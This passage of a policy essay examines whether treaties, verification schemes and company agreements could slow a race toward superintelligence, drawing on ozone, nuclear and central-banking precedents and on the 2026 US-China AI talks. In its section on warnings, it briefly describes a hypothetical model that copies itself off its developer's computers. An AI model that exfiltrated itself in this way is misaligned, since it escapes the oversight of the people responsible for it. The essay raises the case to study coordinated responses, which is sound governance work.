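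Poorer countries had less to gain at first, so the members gave them an extra ten years and set up a fund to pay for the change. Members also refused to trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. The protocol therefore didn't depend on goodwill. Monitoring has also exposed cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal factories, and emissions fell again.

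The members have also kept extending the agreement. In 2016 they added hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs and are harmless to ozone but warm the climate. Rabe (2026) reports that full participation should avoid about 0.4°C of warming by 2100, and that countries can again lose access to markets for non-compliance. Canada ratified this Kigali Amendment in 2017 and Mexico in 2018, but the United States did not ratify it until 2022, after a court rejected the Obama administration's attempt to act without Congress. The agreement survived the delay. *An International Climate Success Story* (Rooper 2024) describes the first recorded fall in atmospheric levels of another group of replacement chemicals, which the protocol is also phasing out.

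Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament, and the others promised never to acquire any. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. For most members, the promise required little change, because they had no plans for a bomb. But South Korea and Taiwan tried to develop one, and both stopped under pressure from the United States, which could have stopped protecting them. Much of the enforcement therefore came from an ally rather than from the treaty.

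India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later. Inspectors missed a large secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War because they mostly visited the sites Iraq had declared.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet every five years to review it, and they make decisions by consensus. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the 2026 meeting broke down over Iran, after regional disputes had also sunk the 2015 and 2022 meetings. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) finds that members were still divided in November over disarmament, the spread of weapons and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The treaty still binds its members despite the failed conferences, because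 they agreed in 1995 to extend it indefinitely.

Having nine nuclear powers instead of 25 is a considerable success if each additional one adds some risk of war. It would not be a success by the standard Yudkowsky applies to superintelligence, since he thinks a single country outside the ban could kill everyone.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how much a state can hide when nobody checks its compliance. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and soon afterwards greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that officially did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western intelligence agencies had suspicions, but they learned the size of the programme only after a senior scientist defected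 in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

The United States gave up very little by signing the Biological Weapons Convention. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, in part because the country had nuclear ones. The treaty required much more of the Soviet Union, which violated it for about twenty years. If an agreement banned a kind of AI research rather than large data centres, AI laboratories would be at least as easy to disguise as the Soviet institutes were, because legal and illegal research would use the same staff and computers.

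Governments tried to add inspections to the convention in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. In September 2025 President Trump proposed to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. The convention has at least kept up with new technology. It bans a purpose rather than a technique, so nobody needs to amend it whenever biologists invent something. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 law article, points out that none of the main biosecurity treaties mentions synthetic biology, but that lawyers generally apply them to new technology as well.

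### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them. It had by far the best verification of the four agreements. NTI's *The End of New START* describes the treaty's short-notice inspections of nuclear bases, regular data exchanges, and joint commission that had to meet at least twice a year. It also credits New START and its predecessors with helping to cut the world's stockpile from 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000.

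The United States and Russia suspended inspections under the New START nuclear treaty during the Covid pandemic, years before the treaty ended, and Russia refused to resume them after invading Ukraine. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to stay within the treaty's limits. The United States then withheld its own data, and it could no longer confirm that Russia was obeying the limit on warheads. Even so, the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* quotes an American assessment "with high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the limits on any large scale. Both sides seem to have shown restraint for almost six years after inspections stopped, probably because neither wanted to pay for a larger arsenal while it expected the other to hold back.

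New START allowed only one extension, of five years, and the United States and Russia used it in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea, but his government had still not formally replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps the two countries' strategic nuclear weapons, according to *The Aftermath*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

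The American government wanted a better treaty that would include China and cover Russia's shorter-range weapons. China has about 600 warheads, nearly three times as many as in 2020, and says that the two larger powers should cut theirs first. Each government's position is reasonable enough from its own point of view, but together they have produced no treaty. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

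Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and announced no negotiations on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

Both sides had largely kept New START's limits, but the treaty ended because both governments had to act together to save it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survives quarrels because its members would have to act to leave it. An AI agreement with an expiry date would face the same danger as New START, probably sooner. China's arsenal took years to grow large enough to upset the bargain between the United States and Russia, but a new AI developer could become important within months.

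### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments began discussing weapons that choose and attack targets without human control in 2013. They met under a UN convention on conventional weapons, whose 128 parties make decisions only by consensus. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to start drafting international rules and gave themselves two years to do it.

Most countries wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia were reluctant. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the weaker result to their opposition. According to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), some countries objected even to the word "negotiate", so the text says that states will "elaborate" an instrument. Meanwhile, armies already use AI to help select targets on the battlefield.

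Poirier and Hoffman found some sign that treaties achieve less when more countries negotiate them, perhaps because negotiators weaken the text until everybody can accept it. The weapons talks fit this pattern. The Montreal Protocol avoided the problem by starting with 24 countries and giving the rest reasons to join later. Its members can also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals they already control, and the result binds everyone, although they have always reached consensus instead. But a smaller forum would not have made the weapons talks easy, because the most reluctant countries are among those with the most advanced weapons, and a treaty without them would mainly bind countries with less to give up.

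### Voters and prevention

A treaty also lasts only if newly elected governments keep to it. Governments that restrain AI would impose costs on companies and workers now to prevent a disaster later, and if they succeeded, voters would notice the costs but not the disaster that had been prevented.

Spending on natural disasters raises the same difficulty. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American election results with records of disasters and government spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparation, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparation prevents about $15 of future damage. This gives presidents an electoral incentive to favor relief over preparation.

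Governments seem to have responded accordingly. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Disaster Relief Helps the Incumbent* reports that American relief spending had risen 13-fold since 1988, while preparedness spending had stayed flat. Voters are probably not the only reason, since disasters also became more expensive.

More recent research is more favourable to voters. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 paper which found that legislators underestimate how much people want to prepare. Both findings can be true, because people may sincerely favour flood defences when asked and still give nobody credit for a flood that didn't happen. Personal experience doesn't seem to make much difference, since Americans in areas prone to fires or hurricanes are no more willing than others to pay for preparation.

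Short-sightedness is therefore partly a problem of visibility, which politicians can do something about. A minister can open a new flood wall in front of the cameras, but it is harder to draw public attention to a decision not to train an AI model.

### Offices for future generations

Some democracies have tried to give people who cannot vote yet a representative inside the government. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, under a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could demand information from government agencies and comment on bills in a dozen fields, and he could in effect delay a bill by asking for time to write an opinion. Members of parliament complained about the cost and the interference. They appointed no successor when his term ended in 2006, and abolished the office in 2010.

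Hungary went further by giving its parliamentary commissioner for future generations, from 2008 the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, the power to investigate complaints, take part in court cases and press authorities to stop projects that damaged the environment. From 2012, a new constitution made the commissioner a deputy to the general ombudsman and removed most of the post's independent powers. The government was weakening other checks on its power at the time, so the change did not simply reflect its opinion of the office.

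Wales passed the Well-being of Future Generations Act in 2015, and the commissioner's office it created has operated for more than ten years. Public bodies must consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and the commissioner can review their work and make recommendations. The bodies must respond publicly but don't have to follow the recommendations. The office has had some influence. In 2019, for instance, the Welsh government cancelled a motorway that the commissioner had opposed, though the first minister also cited the cost.

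Only the office that could not block or delay anything lasted. Three small cases are weak evidence, but they resemble the school orchestras. An institution may survive because it rarely obstructs anyone, so its age is a poor guide to whether it could stop something a government badly wanted.

### Central banks

Independent central banks are the main exception, because they do interfere with what governments want. They raise interest rates, which makes mortgages more expensive and can put people out of work, and elected governments usually let them.

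Independent central banks exist to solve a commitment problem. Suppose a government promises low inflation, and unions and employers agree on wages accordingly. Just before an election, the government can cut interest rates to create a brief boom, and prices rise only after the vote. Unions foresee this and demand higher wages from the start, so the country gets the inflation without much of a boom. The promise is easier to believe if unelected officials set the rates.

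The economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. Public opinion may explain some of this correlation, since a public that hates inflation will both vote for low inflation and protect a bank that delivers it. But the arrangement has been durable. The British government gave up control of interest rates in 1997, and no later government has taken it back, although one would need only a simple majority in parliament to do so.

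Investors also punish interference with central banks quickly, without any court or treaty. When President Erdoğan of Turkey dismissed a central bank governor in March 2021, the third in under two years, the lira fell by as much as 15% when markets next opened. Inflation passed 80% the following year. The risk of such damage did not stop Erdoğan, nor did it deter President Trump from trying to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in August 2025. Cook had to go to court to keep her post. Independence makes interference risky but not impossible, and this seems to be enough in most countries most of the time.

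A central bank also has a target that anyone can check. Statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, so the public can see whether the bank is doing its job without understanding its models. And politicians benefit from the arrangement, because they can blame the bank when borrowing becomes expensive.

### Which of these features AI shares

In trade, ozone policy and central banking, whoever broke the promise soon suffered a loss. Losing access to advanced chips could be a similar penalty for breaking a promise on AI. A country that depends on foreign suppliers would suffer soon after being cut off, much as a country outside the Montreal Protocol lost its trade in the controlled chemicals. But the penalty would be weakest against the country that matters most, the United States, which designs most of the chips and has most of the computing power. It would also weaken over time against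 China, which is trying to build its own supply chain.

Substitutes are harder to find for advanced AI than they were for CFCs or nuclear weapons. DuPont could replace CFCs with another product, and a country without a bomb could rely on an ally's for protection. Under a halt, AI companies could still sell today's models and specialised tools. But a government that wants AI in order to dominate its rivals, or fears that they will dominate it, would have no substitute.

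The ozone negotiators also made a promise that could be kept for decades, by setting a permanent goal and letting the limits change with the science. AI policy needs this flexibility even more, since a fixed limit on the size of training runs would allow more dangerous models every year as methods improved. However, ozone experts could measure what mattered in the air. Inspectors can count chips, but nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous a model is, and METR already considers its estimates unreliable for the most capable models.

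Even successful agreements can be slow to take full effect. The Montreal Protocol took 23 years to end the use of CFCs worldwide, which was acceptable because the ozone layer thins gradually and recovers once the chemicals stop. A superintelligence outside human control could do serious harm before the last members of an agreement complied.

A domestic regulator with the power to stop a training run would have a central bank's difficult job without most of its protections. It would have no equivalent of the monthly inflation figure to show that it was succeeding. The lira fell when Erdoğan dismissed his central bank governor, but share prices would probably rise on the day a government overruled the AI regulator and lifted its limits. The regulator would be more like Shoham's commission, which could delay what the majority wanted and lasted for a single term.

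## Can rivals keep an agreement without trusting each other?

In the 1880s, the railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast agreed to keep their prices high. No court would enforce the agreement, and each railway could win traffic by secretly undercutting the others. The cartel's office therefore collected figures from every member each week and showed everyone the total. A railway whose share fell would suspect cheating, and the members would then all cut their prices for a while. The economist Robert Porter found in 1983 that several such price wars broke out between 1880 and 1886, with high prices in between.

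The railways usually kept their promises without needing to trust each other, because each expected the others to notice and punish a breach. Their agreement was bad for farmers, but rivals who wanted to limit dangerous AI could use the same method.

### How fast detection has to be

Suppose two AI developers, which could be states or companies, promise each other to hold back. Each month, a developer gets one of three results:

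- R, if both hold back
- T, if it secretly races while the other holds back
- P, once the other has found out and races too

Whether the promise holds also depends on the detection delay, L, which is the number of months a developer can race before the other finds out. Finally, it depends on the discount factor, δ, which measures how much the developer cares about the future. If δ is 0.95, a benefit next month is worth 95% as much as the same benefit today.

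A developer that always holds back gets R this month, δR for next month, δ²R for the month after and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A cheat gets T for L months and P in every later month, which adds up to [T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L]/(1 − δ). Holding back is therefore at least as good as cheating if R ≥ T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L. Rearranging this gives the condition for an agreement that needs no outside enforcement:

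δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The top of the fraction is what a cheat gains each month before discovery. The bottom is how far its result falls afterwards.

With the invented values T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. If δ is 0.95, the agreement holds as long as detection takes at most 13 months, because 0.95^13 is about 0.51 and 0.95^14 is about 0.49. If δ is 0.8, the limit is 3 months.

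A developer can have a low δ without being impatient, because the race may end. If there is a 5% chance each month that someone wins or a new government withdraws from the agreement, next month's benefit is only 95% certain. A δ of 0.95 then corresponds to a race that lasts 20 months on average, and a δ of 0.8 to one that lasts 5 months. So believing that superintelligence is near can weaken an agreement, because a government that expects the race to end soon has less to fear from punishment.

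So far, we have assumed that a cheat loses everything it gained once it is discovered. In AI, however, a cheat might keep part of its lead after the other developer starts racing again. The table shows how this changes the longest delay the agreement can survive, still with T = 5 and R = 3.

| What the cheat gets each month after discovery (P) | Longest delay if δ is 0.95 | Longest delay if δ is 0.8 |
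|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 7 months | 1 month |
| 2.5 | 4 months | 1 month |
| 4 | The agreement fails | The agreement fails |

In the last row, the cheat has won a lasting lead that is worth more than restraint. The condition becomes δ^L ≥ 2, which is impossible because δ^L is always below 1 when δ is. The cheat gets 5 a month before discovery and 4 a month afterwards, compared with 3 for keeping its word, so it gains by cheating however quickly inspectors discover it.

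States would have to catch a breach before it produced a superintelligence, because nobody could take one back afterwards, as a sports federation can take back a medal when a runner fails a drug test. This is a good reason to ban development well before it becomes dangerous. The alternative is to reduce what a state can expect to gain from a breach, as Hendrycks and colleagues hope to do by threatening sabotage.

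P also depends on how quickly the injured side can start racing again. A developer that has dismissed its researchers and sold its chips can't retaliate. Keeping them ready would let it retaliate, but would also let it break the agreement more quickly itself.

### False alarms and unknown thresholds

The condition assumes that a developer is never wrong about whether the other is cheating. In the theory that Porter used, a price war could start when nobody had cheated, because a railway could not tell a secret price cut from a week with little grain to ship. If AI inspectors raised a false alarm in 2% of months, there would be a 22% chance of at least one in a year. If any false alarm ended the agreement, it would last about four years on average. Governments could ask for an explanation before they retaliate, but a cheating developer would use the extra time to keep cheating.

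The parties also have to know what limit they must stay below. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which players contribute money to avert a shared disaster. Cooperation collapses when players are unsure how much money is needed, even if they want to cooperate and understand the stakes. Nobody knows at what level of ability AI becomes uncontrollable, so governments would probably do better to agree to limit something they can count, such as chips, and admit that the limit is somewhat arbitrary.

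### What inspectors could check

Large training runs are the easiest activity to check, because they need so many chips for so long. The H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that during training. A data centre with 100,000 of them would need about 29 days for 10^26 operations, the threshold above which a Californian law of 2025 classes a model as "frontier". Inspectors who came every two weeks would therefore arrive while the run was still under way. A cheat could hide 10,000 chips more easily, but would have to keep them hidden for about 290 days to finish the same run.

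Inspectors would start with a register of chips, which is feasible for new chips because so few companies make them. Chips already sold would be harder to register because little is known about where they are. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000, more than enough for the large data centre in the example.

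Inspectors can also estimate the number of chips in a data centre from its power supply. With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 H100s draw about 150 megawatts, so a site with a 150-megawatt connection can't be running many more of them. Inspectors can observe power lines and cooling equipment from outside, without seeing any secrets. But newer chips do more work with the same power, and a developer could spread a training run over many smaller sites. Power use also looks similar whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

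To tell these apart, inspectors would need records of what the chips did. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The developer would declare its training runs and keep a detailed log of each. Inspectors would then repeat small parts of a run to check whether the training described in the log produces the saved snapshots. They wouldn't have to examine every chip. If 1% of the registered chips were working on an undeclared run, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The method works only for registered chips, and only if the records are hard to forge.

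Chips that keep records may also look like spying devices. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed requiring exported AI chips to report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The incident suggests that China would not accept monitoring by features an American company built into its chips, at least unless Chinese engineers could examine them.

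*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution with six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. The two countries could design the separate devices together. If six independent checks each had a 50% chance of catching a cheat, at least one would catch it 98% of the time. However, devices attached to declared chips would not detect a secret data centre, so exposing one might depend on people reporting it. Baker and colleagues also say that engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested some of the technology.

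Whistleblowers may also come forward too late. At δ = 0.95 and P = 1, the delay can be no more than 13 months, but the scientist who revealed the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme defected well over a decade after it began to grow.

### What inspectors could not check

Inspectors can't count improvements in training methods, which shorten the time they have to find hidden chips. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, 10,000 hidden chips that need 290 days to train a dangerous model today would need only about 36 days in two years, which would be too little time for inspectors working at today's pace to find them.

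States could respond by lowering an agreement's limits as methods improve. MIRI's draft treaty starts with a very low limit, requiring states to register and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would draw roughly as much power as two electric cars charging at home, so neither satellites nor electricity companies would find them. States would have to rely on the chip register, informants and searches.

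It would also be hard to verify a ban on using AI to develop better AI. A company may have thousands of copies of a finished model writing software for its customers while other copies, on the same chips in the same building, write software for its own researchers. To tell the two apart, inspectors would have to read the work itself, which is what companies most want to keep secret. The sealed AI inspectors described earlier could help, but they are still prototypes.

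States could therefore probably verify a limit on very large training runs if they built the necessary equipment and let inspectors in. They are much further from being able to verify a limit on AI research. This matters because AI that improves its own methods could produce the lasting lead that makes an agreement fail.

### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The United States and China made several announcements about AI in 2026, but none of the published terms provides for inspections. Before then, the two governments had held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call that meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. As a result, the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Later in 2024,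 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026.

Anthropic's Mythos model helped to restart them. On 7 April 2026, the company announced that Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model publicly. It shared Mythos with selected organisations, none of them Chinese, so that they could improve their defences. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains that China first treated the model's abilities as American hype, but later began to worry that American companies would have such tools while Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure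 remained exposed. China therefore had its own reasons to want rules on misuse and a way to communicate in a crisis.

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and the US and China agreed to hold an official dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the goal was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals, and that talks could begin within four to eight weeks. China announced the dialogue without giving details of what it would cover.

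The September summit in Washington went further. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI and due to meet next by November, and a communication channel for serious AI incidents, which some compared to the Cold War's red telephone. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel. Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) quotes the Chinese foreign minister, who said more generally that the presidents agreed to make good use of their AI dialogues and jointly prevent misuse.

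But it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what the governments would tell each other, as Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This had not changed by mid-November. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Other fields have solved this problem. Mengesha notes that nuclear authorities share a scale for classifying accidents, and that international health rules require governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time.

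The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent was more specific the next day, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, but mentions no agreement on military AI.

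| Summit | What the governments announced | What it obliged anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | An official dialogue on AI | Hold talks, with no agreed date or agenda |
| Washington, September | A dialogue and a channel for serious incidents | Meet by November and set up the channel, with no published rule on when to use it |
| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails" and, by the American account, human involvement in major military decisions | Nothing specific on guardrails; keep a person involved in major operations, with no published way to check |

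*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) observes that neither government has explained how the military pledge would work. The pledge would be very hard to verify, because a general who approves a list of AI-selected targets in ten seconds is still involved in the decision, and a foreign inspector could not easily distinguish that approval from careful judgement.

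### What the talks could achieve

MacCarthy and Schonander think the two countries should not negotiate limits yet. They want technical experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Each country would take whatever precautions it thought wise, without making them depend on the other's. They cite the nuclear statement of 2024 as a model, because each government already favored keeping humans in control.

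This approach avoids the difficulties of detecting and punishing cheating, because a country has no reason to cheat on a precaution it would take whatever its rival did. But the countries would be promising only what they already wanted to do, like the orchestras in Downs and colleagues' comparison that played easy music well. The approach can make both countries safer against criminals who misuse AI, but it does little about a race in which each side would gain by going faster. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, wants agreements that would constrain China and also place "modest constraints" on the United States.

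The incident channel could still help a future agreement because it might prevent false alarms. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described a similar aim for the dialogue, to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But voluntary reports would not help detect cheating sooner, since a government secretly breaking an agreement would not report itself.

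A harder problem is that the American president may not want an agreement that limits the race. On 24 September, Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) reported that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Five days later, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, he said that governing AI with Xi would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors. He said the United States was ahead of every other country and he wanted it to stay ahead. The same article quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson, who opposed a moratorium "because we'll lose the race to China".

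Better verification might help with Johnson's objection, which would lose much of its force if he could see that China was holding back too. It would not resolve Trump's, because he values being ahead. In the terms used earlier, Johnson could be playing an assurance game, while Trump's words fit a collective action problem.

The United States has also already imposed some of the penalties that it might have used to enforce an agreement. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. A threat to cut off supplies deters cheating only if supplies would otherwise continue. The United States could instead offer to relax the restrictions in return for Chinese restraint, but MacCarthy and Schonander oppose linking the two, and many members of Congress want tighter limits.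 China may also be losing interest in such an offer. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own.

### One company's delay

So far, companies have mostly held back on their own rather than by agreement with rivals. They might seem better placed than states to keep such agreements, because courts can enforce their contracts.

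On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and alignment means making it behave as its developers intend. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

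In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks. This is a modelled estimate, but a small effect makes sense when other companies can keep training and Anthropic can continue its own smaller experiments. Any improvements Anthropic makes during those six weeks may do more good than the postponement itself.

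If every leading company delayed, they would presumably gain much more than two or three days, because none of them could fill the gap left by the others. Each would also lose less, since its competitors would not be catching up or pulling ahead. This is a strong case for an agreement, but American law may not allow the companies to make one.

### When safety looks like a cartel

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, even if they put nothing in writing. On 18 September 2026, people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The plaintiffs alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

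An opinion stated in public is not the same as an agreement, and the case may fail. But companies that wanted to slow down together would have to share figures, watch each other and respond when one of them raced ahead, as the railways did. Competition authorities look for such conduct when they suspect a cartel, so the companies would be creating evidence against themselves.

Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because companies could use an exemption to keep prices high or shut out new competitors.

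Guidance from the competition authorities could solve part of the problem. In 2014 the American authorities told companies that they could generally share information about cyberattacks without breaking the law, and similar advice could cover safety tests and dangerous incidents. Guidance that let companies agree to train fewer models would be much harder to write, since the law is meant to prevent competitors from restricting output. Congress could avoid the difficulty by requiring the same delay of every company, because companies would then be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other.

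### Outside evaluators

Evaluators who work inside several companies could give each company some assurance about the others, even if the companies have no direct contact. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees' and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

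OpenAI followed a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a particular area of work. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

METR now works inside two of the leading competitors. If both companies promised the government they would respect the same limit, METR might be able to report whether each had done so without revealing either's secrets to the other. It would also notice some things that no satellite could, such as how much research AI systems are doing, which is the information states most lack about each other.

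METR is not currently obliged to do this, and the arrangements have weaknesses that matter for an agreement. A report that comes out three months late adds three months to the time it takes to detect a breach. Redactions, like those in METR's earlier assessment of Anthropic, can leave a competitor wondering whether the missing pages contain the breach. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can fine or close the bank, whereas METR needs the companies' permission to enter. A company planning to break a promise could withdraw that permission, though a sudden withdrawal would be a useful warning.

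### What happens after a warning

If METR raised an alarm, the companies' written safety policies would not specify how the other companies should respond. Mengesha finds that these policies concentrate on preventing harm inside each company. Anthropic uses "AI Safety Levels", OpenAI classes dangers as "High" or "Critical", and Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels". The policies set out internal warning signs and commit each company to holding back models that lack the required safeguards. But they provide no shared vocabulary for dangers that cross several fields, no agreed way to pass on a warning, and no way to know how other companies would react to one.

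One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself off its developer's computers but fails to improve itself. It is unclear how dangerous this would be, and cloud companies, governments and other AI developers might all need to act. They would be discussing it for the first time during the emergency.

Anthropic does have one rule about its competitors. According to Mengesha, it says it may lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This resembles the railways' threat to cut prices if one of them cheated. A railway price war at least gave farmers cheaper transport, but an AI company that responds to a reckless competitor by becoming less careful endangers everyone else. The company may still need such a rule to survive, but a fine or a loss of access to computing power would be a much better punishment for the competitor.

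Mengesha proposes that AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments file plans with a public authority, stating what each would do if certain events occurred. The authority would compare the plans, find gaps and run exercises. Companies could also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Mengesha admits that some might file impressive plans they had no intention or ability to carry out, and thinks global coordination is unrealistic for now. The scheme could start within one country or between a few allies.

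A bond can sometimes make an agreement work where detection alone fails. In the earlier example, discovery could not deter a cheat that kept a lead worth 4 a month, because restraint was worth only 3. If δ is 0.95 and discovery takes three months, a bond worth about 27 would make cheating unattractive. A rich company could deposit that much, which equals nine months of the benefits of restraint. But if the lead were worth 100 a month, the bond would have to equal 54 years of those benefits. Bonds could therefore support promises about testing or reporting, but probably not a promise to give up superintelligence.

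### A promise that was easy to keep

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, disclosed that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and told the American government before publishing the statement. They did not name the algorithms, and they are keeping their methods secret. Each company also moved up its switch to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, to the first half of 2027.

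The two companies compete fiercely, and either could have won attention by publishing first. But publishing would also have endangered its own customers, and security researchers already customarily warned those at risk before revealing a weakness. Cheating would have gained little and been discovered the same day, so even complete distrust would hardly have mattered. A secret training run, by contrast, could bring an enormous gain and go undetected for months.

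## Can concentrated power be contained?

A company or state that secretly pulled ahead in AI would gain power over its rivals and over its own employees, customers and citizens. Whether these groups could restrain it depends partly on what makes it possible to restrain powerful people today.

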